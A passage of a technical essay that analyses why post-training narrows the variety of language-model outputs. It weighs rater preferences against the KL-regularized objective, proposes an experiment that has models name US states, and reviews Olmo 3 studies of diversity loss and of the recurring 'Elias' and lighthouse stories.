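The estimate of 0.57 also can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues used the log probability per token, while the formula uses that of the whole answer. For an answer of 100 tokens, 0.57 per token corresponds to an α of about 0.006. With β at 0.1, γ is then 1.06, which has almost no effect. With β at 0.001, it is 6.7 again. The ratings therefore support the direction of the effect, but its strength depends on the objective.

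GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the objective itself, meaning the reward together with the penalty for moving away from the base model. They asked what the best possible model under this objective looks like, and found that it seldom spreads its answers over all the good ones. Two answers A and B end up equally probable only if

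reward of B − reward of A = β × (log base probability of A − log base probability of B)

Suppose the base model gives A nine times as often as B, and β is 0.1. B then needs about 0.22 more reward than A for the two to become equally common. With β at 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 between two answers that were equally probable at first makes one e^100 times as likely as the other.

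*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to disagree. It proves that the penalty prevents collapse, because the best model gives every answer some probability. Both conclusions follow from the same formula. An answer e^100 times less likely than its rival still has a probability above zero, but nobody will ever see it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further than GX-Chen and colleagues. It attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising average reward, and the penalty only opposes that pressure.

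If A and B earn equal rewards, the condition can hold only if they were equally probable to begin with. A stays nine times as common as B, whatever the value of β. The objective then neither adds to the base model's variety nor reduces it. To make equally good answers less varied than before, training needs something more, such as raters who favour typical answers. In the formula for γ, the sharpening depends on both that preference, which comes from the data, and β, which comes from the objective. The two papers therefore conflict less than their claims suggest.

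GX-Chen and colleagues tested their theory by training a language model to answer either "1" or "2", with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually the "1" that the base model preferred. They present this as support for their account, but their formula predicts that training will preserve the base model's ratio between the two answers. It also predicts the same ratio in every run, so it cannot explain why different runs settled on different numbers. Chance and the course of training, which are part of how the learner is built, probably turned a modest preference into a complete one.

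Their remedy changes the reward. Every answer above a quality threshold receives

new reward = reward of Z + β × (log base probability of Z − log base probability of the answer)

where Z is the good answer that the base model finds most probable. The less typical an answer is, the more extra reward it gets, and under the best model all good answers become equally probable. In the task with two numbers, many runs then gave both about equally often. In a test with open-ended questions, the average number of distinct answers rose to 4.62 with one version of the remedy, compared with 3.96 under GRPO. A measure of variety in meaning did not improve, however, and stayed below the base model's level.

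This success does not show that the objective caused the collapse. For good answers, the new reward completely replaces the old one, including any bonus that raters gave to typical text. The new reward would therefore restore variety even if that bonus were the only cause of the collapse.

### An experiment to decide between raters and objective

A crossed design could separate the explanations. Zhang and colleagues mention a suitable task, naming a US state. All 50 answers are equally correct, yet post-trained models keep giving California and Texas. An investigator would prepare two sets of comparisons, one with the raters' original choices and one adjusted so that the more typical of two equally good answers wins half the time. The investigator would then train the same base model on each set, with several values of β and from several random starts.

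For every pair of states, the investigator plots the log odds in the trained model against the log odds in the base model and measures the slope of the line. If the raters' preference for typical answers causes the collapse, the slope should be 1 + α/β with the original comparisons and 1 with the adjusted ones. If the objective narrows the answers even without that preference, variety should still disappear with the adjusted comparisons when β is small, because the reward model will never score all 50 states exactly alike. The trained model would then favor whichever states happened to score highest, whether or not they are typical. If runs with the same comparisons and the same β settle on different states, the investigator should suspect the training process.

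### Habits traced in models with open data

The dispute between raters and objective leaves out the example answers, which can remove variety before any reward or comparison comes into play. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed this through Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and a copy of the model after each stage. One line, Think, learned from the written-out reasoning of two other models. Another, Instruct, learned from more varied sources. A third, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The researchers had each model answer every request 16 times and measured how much the answers differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The changes are percentages of the base model's variety:

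| Line | Example answers | Preference pairs (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety while learning from examples. This contradicts an earlier finding by Liu, summarised in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), that training on example answers preserves variety and DPO removes it. The reinforcement learning in Olmo 3 had no penalty for drifting from the base model, yet RL-Zero kept 93 percent of its variety, which limits the claim that maximising reward inevitably leads to collapse.

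Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the composition of the data determines the loss of variety. Think and Instruct were trained with the same methods, which supports this conclusion, but they had different starting points. Instruct began from the Think model that had already learned from its examples, so its 38 percent loss is what remained after it recovered some of the variety lost in Think. Training both lines from the base model would remove this problem. Some of the loss is also an improvement, because a model that stops making mistakes gives fewer different answers. The two models that supplied Think's examples had also been post-trained. If rewards had narrowed their answers, Think could have inherited that narrowness through the examples, much as GPT-5.5 may have inherited goblins.

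Open data also let researchers trace a quirk like OpenAI's. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked each of four models from different developers 5,000 times to write a story. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words. Half had a lighthouse, and a quarter had a character called Elias. The name occurred 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 times in published novels.

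One of the four models belonged to the Olmo 3 family, so Hamilton and Mimno could search its training data. "Elias" was rare in the pretraining text. In the stories used for post-training it occurred 52.7 times per million words, far more often than in novels but about 46 times less often than in the generated stories. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0 percent in the example answers, 8.0 percent in the preference data and 10.9 percent in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that frequency in the training data cannot explain the habit. They speculate that alignment steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which many of the other stories contained, leaving the lighthouse keepers as a safe choice.

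*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes Hamilton and Mimno's work as an end-to-end attribution of the habit to its source documents. This overstates their result, because they found where the words occur but did not retrain the model without them. Overall frequency may also be the wrong statistic. Most requests for stories specify a setting or characters, but the test prompts were only "Write a story" or something similar. If lighthouses are common among the few training stories that answer such open requests, those examples could explain the habit even though the words are rare overall.

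The preference data could also show whether the objective favoured Elias. Each pair contains an accepted and a rejected answer, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted ones. The comparisons directly reward the 11 words only if they are rarer in the rejected answers, in which case DPO could amplify them. Retraining the model without the 3,053 stories would then show whether those examples were necessary for the habit.
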